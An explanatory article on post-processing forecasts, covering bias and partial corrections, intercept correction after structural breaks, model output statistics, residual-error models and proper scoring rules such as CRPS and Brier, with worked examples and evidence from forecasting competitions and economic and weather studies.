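# Post-processing of forecasts: bias correction, combination and recalibration, and the evidence on their gains

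## What post-processing is and how its gains are measured

Post-processing means changing a forecast after a model or a person has produced it. The change may remove a recurring error, combine the forecast with others of the same quantity, or widen or narrow its stated uncertainty. Weather services correct the raw output of their atmospheric models, electricity traders turn single price forecasts into ranges, and organisers of forecasting tournaments pool and adjust the probabilities that people or language models give to political events. The forecasting model does not change. A correction requires only a record of past forecasts and outcomes, so it can work even when the model is inaccessible or too expensive to refit. It also assumes that future errors will resemble past ones.

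Definitions of post-processing vary. In *Understanding machine learning-based forecasting methods*, Bojer (2022) limits the term to adjustments to a model's output, such as replacing a negative sales forecast with zero, and treats combining several models as a separate step. A broader definition that includes combination is more convenient for comparing gains, because combining also starts from finished forecasts and removes errors that the other corrections could also remove.

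### Three operations on one forecast

If a shop's model predicts one month ahead that June sales will be 200 units, that single number is a point forecast. A predictive distribution gives probabilities for all possible outcomes, often as a set of quantiles. For example, sales should stay below the 0.9 quantile with probability 0.9. When the question has only two answers, such as whether June sales will exceed 200, a single probability specifies the whole distribution. The base forecast is the forecast before post-processing, in any of these forms.

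A forecast error is the outcome minus a forecast issued before the outcome was known. Over the past four months the shop's errors were +22, −2, +14 and +6, so sales exceeded the forecast by 10 units on average. The manager could add those 10 units to the June forecast of 200, making it 210, or average the 200 with a second model's forecast, say 224, to get 212. The manager could also keep the forecast at 200 and change the interval around it. The software gives an 80% interval of 190 to 210, but only two of the last four outcomes fell within 10 units of the forecast. This suggests an interval more like 180 to 220, though four months is thin evidence.

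Methods often mix these operations. Quantile regression, for example, predicts each quantile from the point forecast with a separate straight line, so it shifts the forecast and changes its spread in one step.

### Bias and variance

The usual yardstick for point forecasts is mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between outcomes *y* and forecasts *f*:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (y − f)²

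For the shop it is (484 + 4 + 196 + 36)/4 = 180. Now write each error as the average error, 10, plus a deviation from it: +12, −12, +4 and −4. Squaring and averaging gives the square of the average, the average squared deviation, and a cross term that vanishes because the deviations sum to zero. Hence

MSE = bias² + variance of the errors, or 180 = 100 + 80.

Bias here means the part of the error that persists on average, so a forecaster could predict it. Training slides from DHIS2, a health-data platform, illustrate its practical effect with a business that keeps running out of stock because it always underpredicts.

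A constant shift can reduce the squared bias but doesn't change the variance. At best, the shop's shift reduces the mean squared error of 180 by 100. But the manager estimated the 10-unit bias from four noisy errors. The true bias may be 4 units or zero, in which case the shift can make the forecasts less accurate.

Combining forecasts mainly reduces error variance. If two forecasts each have error variance 80 and their errors have correlation ρ, their average has error variance 40(1 + ρ). That is 40 when the errors are uncorrelated, 60 when ρ is 0.5, and 80 when ρ is 1. The bias of the average is the average of the biases, so biases of +10 and −6 give +2, but averaging two forecasts that are both biased by −10 leaves the bias at −10.

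Widening an interval symmetrically changes neither part, because the point forecast stays the same. Its benefit can be measured only with scores that evaluate the whole distribution.

No post-processing operation can remove the part of the variance that comes from unpredictability in sales, so even an excellent correction may improve forecasts of a noisy series only slightly. The measured gain also depends on the error measure. Gneiting (2011), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, reports from surveys that businesses widely use absolute error and absolute percentage error as well as squared error. Expected squared error is lowest when the forecast is the mean, and expected absolute error is lowest when it is the median. The mean and median differ when sales have a long upper tail, so a correction that improves one measure can worsen the other.

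### Why residuals flatter a model

The shop's four errors are genuine forecast errors because each forecast was made before the outcome. Fitting a model also produces in-sample residuals, which are the observed values minus the values the model fits to those same months. These residuals look much like forecast errors, but they are usually too small to show how large the model's forecast errors will be.

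A simple model shows why residuals understate forecast errors. Suppose monthly sales vary independently around a fixed level with variance 120, and a shop forecasts each new month with the average of the past twelve. Because the average is computed from those twelve months, it lies closer to them than the true level does, and the expected squared residual is 120 × 11/12 = 110. A new month is not part of the average, so the expected squared forecast error is the month's own variance, 120, plus the variance of the average, 120/12 = 10, for a total of 130. Extra parameters widen the gap. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a set of University of New Mexico lecture slides, uses the same averaging method as an example and explains why fitted values are often not true forecasts.

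Residuals can also understate forecast errors for other reasons. Software often chooses the form of the model by its fit to the same data, which tends to favour a model that happened to fit well. *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues, 2026) uses an exponential smoothing routine that picks among 15 candidates this way, with a penalty for complexity. Residuals also usually measure errors one step ahead, while the shop may need a forecast for next year. For the Theta method, a simple blend of trend and smoothing, the standard error at *h* months is the one-month figure times √(1 + (h − 1)α²), where α is the smoothing parameter. With α = 0.5, the error at twelve months is almost twice the error at one month. And if customers change their habits after the fitting period, the residuals don't reflect the change.

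Residuals can fail to show any bias at all. In a regression with a constant term, they sum to zero by construction, as OTexts' *7.3 Evaluating the regression model* explains, so their average is zero however biased the forecasts are. *3.4 Evaluating forecast accuracy* therefore gives the rule that a model's accuracy can only be determined from data that were not used to fit it. Residuals may still be informative about the shape of the error distribution, and some methods rescale them for that purpose.

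To collect many genuine forecast errors, forecasters run a rolling-origin test. They go back to a past date, fit the model to the data available then, forecast, record the error, move the date forward and repeat. Any correction they test must also use only the data available at the time. If they forecast three months ahead, they can fit a correction applied in May only to forecasts issued in February or earlier, because the outcomes of later forecasts are still unknown. The past forecasts and outcomes used to fit the correction form the calibration sample. Zaborowski and colleagues found that, for three standard models on series of 27 years of monthly data, producing the rolling forecasts took roughly 180 to 215 times as long as producing the ordinary forecast, which partly explains why people use residuals instead.

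### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the shop gives a 70% chance to "sales above 200" on many occasions, sales should exceed 200 on about 70% of them. The common check for intervals is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside intervals of a stated level. If 80% intervals contained the outcome in 12 of the last 20 months, their coverage is 60% and they are probably too narrow. Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distribution is, regardless of the outcome. One measure of it is the average width of the intervals.

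Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, put the aim of probabilistic forecasting as maximal sharpness subject to calibration. The order matters, since anyone can produce a sharp forecast by overstating what they know. (They also separate several finer notions of calibration, which matter once a method starts to reshape whole distributions.)

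### Scores for quantiles, distributions and events

A correction often improves coverage but worsens width, or the reverse. A scoring rule combines both into a single penalty. All the scores below measure error, so lower is better. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) reverses the sign, so higher is better.

The pinball loss scores one quantile. For level *p*, forecast *q* and outcome *y*,

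loss = p(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − p)(q − y) if y < q.

Suppose the shop's forecast *q* of the 0.9 quantile for June sales is 220. Sales of 230 give a loss of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and sales of 210 give a loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1. Raising *q* by one unit reduces the loss by 0.9 when sales are above it and increases the loss by 0.1 when they are below. The average loss is therefore lowest when sales stay below *q* nine times in ten, as they should for a 0.9 quantile.

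The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, scores a whole distribution. With *F(z)* the forecast probability that the outcome is at most *z*,

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where the indicator 1{y ≤ z} is 1 once *z* has reached the outcome and 0 before. An equivalent form is E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|, where *X* and *X′* are independent draws from the forecast. Let the shop give probability one third each to 190, 210 and 230, and let sales come in at 220. Between 190 and 210 the gap between *F* and the indicator is 1/3, between 210 and 220 it is 2/3, and between 220 and 230 it is 1/3 again. Squaring and multiplying by the lengths gives 2.2 + 4.4 + 1.1, or about 7.8 units.

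For a point forecast the CRPS reduces to the absolute error, so a point forecast of 210 would have scored 10. Had sales been exactly 210, it would have scored 0, better than the spread-out forecast's 4.4. Many studies compute the CRPS from quantiles, as twice the average pinball loss over evenly spaced levels. Zaborowski and colleagues use 99 levels.

The Brier score serves for single events. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not, averaged over events:

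Brier = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

A forecast of 0.7 that June sales exceed 200 has a Brier score of 0.09 if they do and 0.49 if they do not. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. Gneiting and Raftery sum the squared errors over both possible answers, which doubles every figure, so readers need to check which version a published Brier score uses. The CRPS is the Brier score added up over every possible threshold.

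### Why the score must be proper

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report gives a worse expected score. Suppose an event has a 0.7 chance of happening. Under the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome y (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), a forecast of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and a forecast of 1 has an expected penalty of 0.30. If the score is instead the absolute difference |p − y|, the forecast of 0.7 has the larger expected penalty, 0.42 against 0.30. This matters for recalibration because a method is fitted to whatever score its designer chose, and fitting it to the absolute difference would make it push every probability towards 0 or 1.

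Judging a recalibration requires scores as well as a check of calibration, because an uninformative forecast can be perfectly calibrated. The shop could ignore its model and issue the distribution of all its past monthly sales every month. As long as the business stayed stable, the forecast's probabilities would match the observed frequencies in the long run, but it would not help distinguish December from February.

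Gneiting and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation of 10,000 rounds. In each round they drew a state from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution centred on that state, also with variance 1. One forecaster knew the state and issued the correct distribution. The climatological forecaster, named after forecasts that use only the historical record, ignored the state. The others knew the state but distorted it.

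| Forecaster | What it issues | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | The correct distribution | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | The same long-run distribution every time | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |
| Unfocused | The correct distribution mixed with a copy shifted by one unit, up or down | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Hamill's | At random: half a unit too high, half a unit too low, or too wide | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |

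Coverage hardly separates the forecasters. Hamill's forecaster never issues the right distribution, but its coverage looks fine because its errors cancel out over the rounds. The CRPS ranks the ideal forecaster first and the uninformative one last. A recalibration method that just pulled every forecast towards the long-run distribution of outcomes would score poorly on the CRPS, even though it would pass a coverage test.

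Coverage and width are still useful as diagnostics, because a CRPS alone doesn't show what went wrong. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, describe using such checks in weather forecasting to find out whether a forecast needs post-processing and whether the post-processing worked.

### Skill scores

Raw scores depend on units and on how hard the series is to forecast. Studies therefore report gains as a skill score, the percentage by which a method lowers the error of a named benchmark:

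skill = 1 − (score of the method / score of the benchmark)

This is the general formula in Gneiting and Raftery, applied to scores where a perfect forecast gets zero. A negative value means that the method did worse than the benchmark. If the shop's correction reduced mean squared error on later months from 180 to 90, its skill would be 50%. Using root mean squared error, its skill would be 29%, so percentages from different studies can be compared only when they use the same measure. The benchmark matters just as much, because a correction looks better beside a crude forecast than beside a good one.

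The measured gain across many series also depends on how the error ratios are averaged. If a method halves the error on one series and doubles it on another, the arithmetic mean of the ratios is 1.25, which suggests a loss. Zaborowski and colleagues use the geometric mean, which is 1, meaning no change. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, though for the Brier score the advantage from gaming them shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows.

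### Where the evidence comes from

Much of the evidence on gains comes from large public tests. The organisers fix the data and the score in advance, and participants submit without knowing the outcomes.

The M competitions are named after the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, who has run them since 1982. M1, M2 and M3 asked for point forecasts of time series. According to *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023), M1, M3, M4 and M5 each scored forecasts on a single withheld stretch at the end of each series, while M2 ran in three rounds with new data in between. A single stretch gives weaker evidence about any one series than a rolling test does, but the competitions compensate by using many series.

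The M4 competition, in 2018, had 100,000 series, from yearly to hourly. According to the Makridakis Open Forecasting Center's *M4 competition* page, the organisers scored point forecasts by OWA, an average of two scaled errors relative to a simple benchmark, and 95% intervals by MSIS, which adds a heavy penalty for each miss to the interval's width. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes the 2020 contest, which had 42,840 series of daily unit sales at Walmart, from single products in single stores to company totals, with forecasts for 28 days. The organisers scored these forecasts by a weighted, scaled root mean squared error. A parallel contest on the same series scored quantiles by pinball loss.

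The M6 competition ran live in twelve four-week rounds from March 2022. For each of 100 stocks and exchange-traded funds, teams gave the probability that its return would rank in each fifth of the group. The competition scored these forecasts with the ranked probability score, a counterpart of the CRPS for ordered categories. A perfect score is 0, and a team that gave every fifth a probability of 0.2 would score 0.16.

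The Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014 covered electricity demand, electricity prices, wind power and solar power. Teams submitted 99 quantiles for each hour over successive rounds, and the organisers scored the forecasts by pinball loss.

In 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting weekly forecasts by many research teams of reported cases, deaths and hospital admissions over the following weeks. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) mentions a European counterpart for cases and deaths. Teams submitted a median and a set of central intervals, up to 23 quantiles in total. The usual measure is the weighted interval score, which approximates the CRPS from those quantiles.

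Geopolitical forecasting tournaments cover single events. The US intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored the best-known tournament from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a certain leader leaving office by a certain date. They could revise their forecasts until the question closed, and the organisers averaged the doubled version of the Brier score over the days the question was open.

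## Correcting bias from past errors

The simplest correction adds the average past error to the next forecast. Whether this helps depends on the size of the true bias, the noise in the errors and the number of errors on record.

### When the mean correction pays

Write each forecast error as a fixed bias *b* plus noise *u*. The noise averages zero, has variance *s*², and is independent from one forecast to the next. Without a correction, the expected squared error of the next forecast is *b*² + *s*². The average of *n* past errors equals *b* plus the average noise *ū*, which has variance *s*²/*n*. Once the manager has added that average to the forecast, the remaining error is

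(b + u) − (b + ū) = u − ū,

and its expected square is s² + s²/n. The bias has gone, but the estimate has brought in some noise of its own. Hence

change in mean squared error = s²/n − b².

If a forecast has a bias *b* of 3 and a noise standard deviation *s* of 10, its mean squared error is 9 + 100 = 109. Subtracting the average of *n* past errors removes the 9 due to bias but adds *s*²/*n*, because the average is itself noisy. With five past errors, the correction adds 20 and removes 9, which raises the mean squared error by 11. It breaks even at *n* = *s*²/*b*² = 100/9, or about 11 errors. With 50 errors, it lowers the mean squared error by 7, roughly 6% of the original figure, and even an unlimited number of past errors could lower it by only 9.

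The correction is worth making when the true bias is larger than *s*/√*n*, the standard error of the average, but the manager knows only the estimated bias. *Debiasing forecasts* (2003) examines a proposal to correct only when an F-test rejects the hypothesis that the forecasts are unbiased, which guards against correcting for noise. But a test of the mean error at the usual 5% level rejects only when the estimated bias exceeds about two standard errors, so some biases worth removing will go uncorrected.

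### Adding only part of the average error

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between the whole correction and none. If the manager adds a fraction *k* of the average error, the expected squared error becomes

s² + (1 − k)²b² + k²s²/n.

The middle term is the bias left in place and the last is the noise let in. Setting the derivative with respect to *k* to zero gives the best fraction:

k = b² / (b² + s²/n).

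In the example with five errors, the best fraction is 9/(9 + 20), or about 0.31. Adding 31% of the average error lowers the mean squared error by 2.8, whereas the full correction raised it by 11. With 50 errors, the best fraction is 0.82. The fraction doesn't have to be exact, since any positive fraction below twice the best one still lowers the mean squared error. At *n* = 5, adding half of the average error lowers it by 1.75.

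*k* depends on *b*, which is unknown, so it has to be estimated. For the shop, the four errors have an estimated variance of 320/3, or 107 (dividing by *n* − 1), so the squared standard error of their average is about 27. The square of the average error, 100, overstates *b*² by this amount on average, so the estimate of *b*² is 73. The estimated *k* is then 73/100, and the manager would add about 7 units instead of 10. With only four errors, this estimate is very uncertain. A firm with thousands of products can do better by estimating the typical squared bias from all of them.

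### Persistent errors and drifting bias

Real forecast errors are rarely independent. When one-year forecasts are issued every quarter, consecutive forecasts overlap by nine months, so one surprise affects several errors in a row. Suppose neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step. The variance of a five-error average then rises from 20 to 44.5. For a forecast far enough ahead that the correlation has faded, subtracting the full average raises the expected squared error by 35.5 instead of 11. The number of past errors needed to break even rises from 11 to about 32, and the best fraction of the average to subtract at *n* = 5 falls from 0.31 to 0.17.

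The same correlation helps when forecasting one step ahead, because the next error resembles those just observed. Their average therefore predicts some of the noise as well as the bias, and the full five-error correction gains about 3. A correction can thus work at short horizons and fail at long ones, even with identical data.

When the bias drifts, old errors become a poorer guide to its current value. Suppose the bias is now 3 and takes a random step with standard deviation 1 each period. Correcting by the average of the last 50 errors, which reduced mean squared error by 7 when the bias was constant, now increases it by about 10. The best window, about 17 errors, balances noise against drift. Even then, the estimate's error variance is 12, which exceeds the squared bias of 9, so the full correction increases mean squared error with any window.

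Instead of cutting the record off, a forecaster can let the weights fade. After each outcome the correction moves a fraction α of the way towards the latest error:

new correction = old correction + α(latest error − old correction).

With a steady bias, this estimate is as noisy as a plain average of (2 − α)/α errors, or 19 errors when α is 0.1. In the drifting example, the best α is close to 0.1 and gives an error variance of 10.5, which is somewhat better than the best window but still too high to justify a full correction. At α = 1, the method uses only the latest error.

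### Fitting a line through forecasts and outcomes

A constant shift can't repair forecasts that are too high when they are high and too low when they are low. For that, a forecaster can regress past outcomes on past forecasts,

y = α + βf + v,

and replace each new forecast *f* with α + β*f*, where α now stands for the intercept. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, set out this method and credited the economist Henri Theil, who had named it the "optimal linear correction". They split the mean squared error into three parts:

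MSE = bias² + (1 − β)² × variance of the forecasts + variance of v.

The shift removes the bias term, and adjusting the line's slope to 1 removes the slope term. Neither changes the variance of *v*.

Mincer and Zarnowitz split the mean squared error of American business forecasts from the 1950s and early 1960s into bias, slope and residual components. One group's consumption forecasts were too low by $8.8 billion on average, against a mean outcome of $296 billion. Bias made up 76% of their mean squared error and slope 12%. For the same group's ten forecasts of plant and equipment spending, bias made up only 4% and slope 44%. The line fitted to these forecasts was 13.3 + 0.605*f*, where *f* is the forecast in billions of dollars. Using it as a correction would lower a forecast of $40 billion to $37.5 billion and raise one of $25 billion to $28.4 billion.

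Those shares describe what a correction could have removed with hindsight. Estimating two coefficients adds about 2/*n* of the residual variance to the error of a new forecast, twice as much as the mean correction adds. In-sample residuals also understate that variance. A rough allowance for both effects cuts the apparent 48% gain on plant and equipment to about 22%. Mincer and Zarnowitz also said the gain depends on the forecasting method and the process behind the series staying basically unchanged.

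### A bias that depends on the error measure

These calculations all use squared error, and the same correction can make forecasts worse under another measure. Forecasters often model the logarithm of sales, because sales tend to vary in proportion to their level, and then take the exponential to convert the forecast back to units. If the errors on the log scale are normal with mean zero and standard deviation *s*, the exponential of the log forecast is the median of sales. The mean is higher by a factor of exp(*s*²/2), which is 1.13 when *s* = 0.5.

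Suppose the back-transformed forecast is 100. Its errors average +13 over a long record, although the forecast is unbiased on the log scale, so the mean correction would raise it to 113. That lowers the expected squared error by 4.6% but raises the expected absolute error by 3.1%, from 43.4 to 44.7, because the median minimises absolute error. A forecaster judged on absolute error should therefore not apply the mean correction, and should estimate any shift from the median of past errors instead. The same caution applies to multipliers such as those some M5 teams used on their sales forecasts.

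### Shifting the forecast after a structural break

Bias can appear suddenly after a structural break, which is a lasting change in the process that generates the data, such as a fall in the normal rate of unemployment. The Economics Observatory, a British economics website, identifies shifts in long-run means and trends as the main source of systematic forecast failure, because models keep forecasting the old mean. Economists respond with intercept correction, which adds the latest error, or an average of the last few, to the constant term of the model's equation, and so to the forecasts.

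For a single step ahead, the break-even formula applies with *n* = 1. If the mean jumps by 20 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the uncorrected forecast has a mean squared error of 500. Adding the latest error to the forecast reduces this to 200. Adding the average of the last four errors instead gives 350 at first, because only one of them comes from after the break. Three periods later, all four come from after the break, and the mean squared error falls to 125. If there has been no break, adding the latest error doubles the mean squared error from 100 to 200.

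Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, derived the same trade-off for models of several linked variables. The increase in error variance is larger for forecasts several steps ahead. When they carried the correction through every step, the error variance more than doubled, because noise in the correction accumulates. Chevillon (2008) also found, by algebra and simulation, that intercept correction does better than iterating a one-step model when there are breaks, unless the break comes towards the end of the sample.

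Clements and Hendry tested the idea on British wages, prices and unemployment. Their model had an equilibrium term that pulled wages and prices back towards a long-run relationship. They estimated the model on data up to the end of 1979 and then forecast the 1980s and early 1990s, when the old relationship no longer held. From each successive quarter they forecast 1 to 12 quarters ahead, which gave 53 errors at the shortest horizon and 42 at the longest. They compared this model with a simpler one that had no equilibrium term and used only changes in the variables. The root mean squared errors for hourly earnings below, in per cent, are calculated from the means and standard deviations they reported.

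| Quarters ahead | No correction | Latest error added | Average of latest four added | Model of changes, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| 12 | 9.6 | 12.6 | 9.0 | 7.5 |

At 12 quarters, adding the latest error cut the average overprediction of earnings from 8.9% to 3.2% but raised the standard deviation of the errors from 3.7% to 12.2%. For prices at that horizon, both corrections removed nearly all of a 5.5% bias, but the root mean squared error rose from 7.4% to 15.2% with the latest error and to 10.6% with the average of four. The model in the last column, which omits the outdated equilibrium term, complicates the case for correcting at all because it forecast earnings about as well or better from four quarters on without correction.

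### Economic forecasts corrected in real time

Correcting forecasts by experienced professionals, who can also see their own past errors, is a harder test. Croushore (2026), in *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, used the average one-year-ahead inflation forecast from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Its mean error over 1971–2018 was only about −0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.2, because periods of overprediction and underprediction offset each other. Rolling tests still rejected unbiasedness.

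Croushore then simulated a researcher who, each quarter from late 1980 to 2018, estimated the mean forecast error over the previous five or ten years. The researcher added all or half of that error to the new forecast, either every quarter or only when the rolling test rejected unbiasedness. Because official inflation figures are revised, Croushore also tried three ways of measuring the past outcomes. The table gives the range of changes in root mean squared error across these choices.

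| Share of the mean error added | Every quarter | Only when the test rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All | +6% to +25% | −5% to +8% |
| Half | −4% to +7% | −6% to no change |

Halving the correction improved the result in all twelve comparisons, as expected from the partial-correction formula when the bias is small relative to its standard error. None of the differences from the original survey was statistically significant, though, so the evidence for a real gain is weak. When the researcher corrected every quarter, ten-year windows did worse than five-year windows, which fits a bias that changes sign. An earlier version of the paper, Croushore (2025), studied forecasts of corporate profits and also found a bias that was clear in-sample but varied too much over time to exploit easily.

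Such sign changes can occur when forecasts are biased toward a target. Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, found that one quarter and three quarters ahead, the bank tended to forecast too much inflation when inflation was below its target and too little when it was above. These errors largely cancel in an average over both situations. Seong and Lee tried two corrections. One used a rolling mean of past errors, with the window chosen at each date by its past performance. The other added an estimated fraction of the latest error.

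Adding a fraction of the latest error lowered the root mean squared error by 26% one quarter ahead and by 7% two quarters ahead in 2016–2019, but raised it by more than 20% three quarters ahead. From 2020 to mid-2024, after the pandemic began, it raised the error at all three horizons. The rolling mean did worse in that later period, with errors 22% to 30% higher than the bank's own, even for forecasts of the half-year about to end. Seong and Lee also tried the linear correction of Mincer and Zarnowitz, which consistently failed to help. Each period covers at most nine half-yearly outcomes, so the exact percentages are not very reliable, but the deterioration is plausible given how abruptly inflation rose and then fell.

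Arai (2014) got better results in *Using forecast evaluation to improve the accuracy of the Greenbook forecast*, correcting the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts with a regression that included an older forecast and the staff's later revisions to it. If the staff had habitually overreacted to news, for example, the regression would shrink their latest revision. Arai used data from 1984 to 2005 (from 1986 for core consumer prices), set aside the first 40 quarters for estimation and corrected the later forecasts in simulated real time.

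Correcting bias with a rolling 40-quarter window cut the root mean squared error by up to 18% for the GDP deflator, a broad price index, and by 6% to 13% for consumer prices. When Arai used all past data instead, the gains for the deflator nearly disappeared, which suggests that the staff's errors drifted over time. But the rolling correction made forecasts of core consumer prices, which exclude food and energy, up to 14% worse at longer horizons, and GDP growth forecasts 5% to 8% worse at every horizon. The method gave users no way to know in advance which series would improve.

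### Model output statistics in weather forecasting

A bias is much easier to learn in weather forecasting, because a model issues forecasts every day for the same places and part of its error has a fixed physical cause. For example, a model whose grid cell averages a valley and the surrounding hills tends to place the valley station at the wrong height, and so forecasts the wrong temperature. If the station has a bias of 1.5 °C and independent noise of 2.5 °C, the mean correction needs about three days of past errors before it improves the forecast on average. Errors persist from one day to the next, so in practice it would need more days, but a month of forecasts is usually enough to remove much of the bias.

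The standard method is called model output statistics (MOS). Dallavalle (2020) dates the first MOS product for the whole contiguous United States to January 1972, when statistical forecasts of the probability of precipitation replaced forecasters' subjective ones. Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry defined the method in a paper that December. In their definition, quoted in NOAA's *What is MOS?*, forecasters work out how a "predictand" relates statistically to the output of a numerical weather model. The predictand is the quantity to forecast, such as tomorrow's maximum temperature at one airport.

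In its basic form MOS is a linear correction with more predictors:

y = a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + v.

Here *x*₁ might be the model's temperature forecast, *x*₂ its humidity forecast and *x*₃ the temperature that the station reported this morning. NOAA also includes geographic and climatic data. Meteorologists fit the coefficients on an archive of past model output and matching observations, then apply them to each new model run. MOS can also predict quantities that the model doesn't forecast. Course notes from the University of Maryland give visibility and the probability of thunderstorms as examples, and describe MOS as the "gold standard" of weather post-processing under ideal circumstances. Those circumstances include a stable model, because an upgrade can make the model's biases differ from those in the archive.

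AI weather models, which learn from past weather data instead of solving physical equations, need similar corrections. In *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025) applied the existing correction system of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, unchanged, to AIFS, an AI model from the European weather centre ECMWF. The system subtracts the average bias of the previous 30 days for each grid point and lead time. It also adjusts temperature for altitude and recalibrates the forecast probabilities. Trotta and colleagues checked the resulting forecasts of temperature, dew point (a measure of humidity) and wind speed at 569 weather stations over about 16 weeks of 2024.

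The accuracy gains for AIFS were comparable to those for ECMWF's physics-based models. In some cases they exceeded a day of forecast skill, meaning that a corrected forecast for day four was at least as accurate as a raw forecast for day three. Not all of that gain comes from the bias correction, because the system does several things at once. Some bias remained. The system learns from a gridded estimate of the weather that is itself biased relative to the stations. A correction for a forecast ten days ahead can use only errors from forecasts at least ten days old, so Trotta and colleagues suggest that it may miss seasonal changes in bias and errors particular to the current weather.

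Station-by-station correction remains a strong benchmark for newer methods. *Vernier* (2026) compared MOS with a neural network that refines the output of a high-resolution American weather model, at stations with observations since 2017. The network's mean absolute error was 17% lower than that of the best MOS for temperature and 25% lower for dew point. Errors in both depended more on the weather than on the site, so an average over all kinds of weather can't capture how they vary.

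## Predicting the remaining error with a second model

A constant shift treats all forecasts alike, and a fitted line adjusts them only by their size. A second model can also use other information from the forecast date, such as the recent history of the series, the calendar, or errors on similar past occasions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Produce base forecasts from past dates with a rolling-origin test.
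2. When the outcomes arrive, record each error together with the information available at the forecast date.
3. Fit a second model that predicts the error from that information.
4. Add the predicted error to the new base forecast.

Suppose the shop's model leaves out promotions, which run in one month out of three. Its errors average +30 units in promotion months and zero in the others. The mean correction adds 10 units every month, leaving average errors of +20 and −10, so the part of the mean squared error due to promotions falls from 300 to 200. A second model that uses the promotion calendar could remove all 300.

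### Hybrids, boosting and Card's calibration step

In an early form of this method, Zhang (2003) fitted an ARIMA model, which forecasts a series linearly from its own recent values and forecast errors, and then trained a small neural network to predict nonlinear patterns in the residuals. The final forecast was the sum of the two models' forecasts. On sunspot numbers, Canadian lynx trappings and the pound–dollar exchange rate, the hybrid had a lower squared error than either model alone.

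Biswas, Elahi and colleagues (2026), in *One Step Closer to Ground Truth*, use transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, for both the initial forecast and the prediction of its error. The second transformer forecasts the residuals from their own recent values. To avoid overcorrection, they multiply its output by a factor between 0 and 1. The scheme improved accuracy on all eight datasets in the main experiments, according to the literature review in *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (Spoek, Ben Hicham and colleagues, 2026).

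Boosting repeats the same step many times. It starts from a crude forecast, fits a small decision tree to the errors, adds a fraction of the tree's prediction, recomputes the errors and fits the next tree:

new forecast = old forecast + ν × (tree fitted to the current errors).

With ν = 0.1, even trees that fitted the current errors perfectly would leave 35% of the original errors after ten rounds. The small steps matter because every round uses the same training data, and later trees increasingly fit noise. Practitioners usually stop adding trees when the error on held-out data stops falling.

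The Card method, which Doornik, Castle and Hendry entered in the M4 competition, also adjusts a first forecast with a second model, but it does not fit that model to past forecast errors. Card first averages two simple forecasts, one from a damped trend and one from an autoregression. Its "calibration" step appends this average to the series as if it had been observed, fits a richer autoregressive model to the extended series, and takes the fitted values over the forecast period as the final forecast. Card finished ninth for point forecasts in M4, but that ranking reflects the averaging as well as the calibration.

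### How predictable the errors must be

Let *e* be the error of the base forecast and *p* a signal known at the forecast date, such as last month's sales. The best correction of the form *a* + *bp* has the slope *b* = Cov(*e*, *p*)/Var(*p*). Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MORA*, prove that it lowers the mean squared error, relative to the best constant correction, by

Cov(e, p)² / Var(p) = ρ² × variance of e,

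where ρ is the correlation between the error and the signal. A correlation of 0.2 is therefore worth 4% of the error variance, and a correlation of 0.1 only 1%.

Estimating the slope loses some of this gain, as in the break-even calculation for the mean correction. With *n* independent past errors, the loss is about (1 − ρ²)/*n* of the error variance. The gain exceeds this loss only with more than 24 errors when ρ is 0.2, and more than 99 when ρ is 0.1. If 78 predictors together explain 4% of the variance, ordinary regression needs about 1,900 independent errors (78 × 24) to break even. Overlapping forecasts provide fewer independent errors than there are forecasts.

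Ridge regression reduces this problem by penalising large coefficients, which pulls the predicted error towards zero when the evidence is weak. It applies the same idea as adding only part of the average error, but with many predictors. Neural networks can find patterns that a linear model misses, but they can also fit noise more easily.

### Correcting a model without refitting it

Recent work mostly corrects frozen models, whose parameters stay fixed, because large neural networks take a lot of computation to refit and some are accessible only through an interface. Many of these frozen models are time-series foundation models, which developers pretrain on many series and users apply to new ones without refitting. The correction methods differ mainly in the information they use to predict the error.

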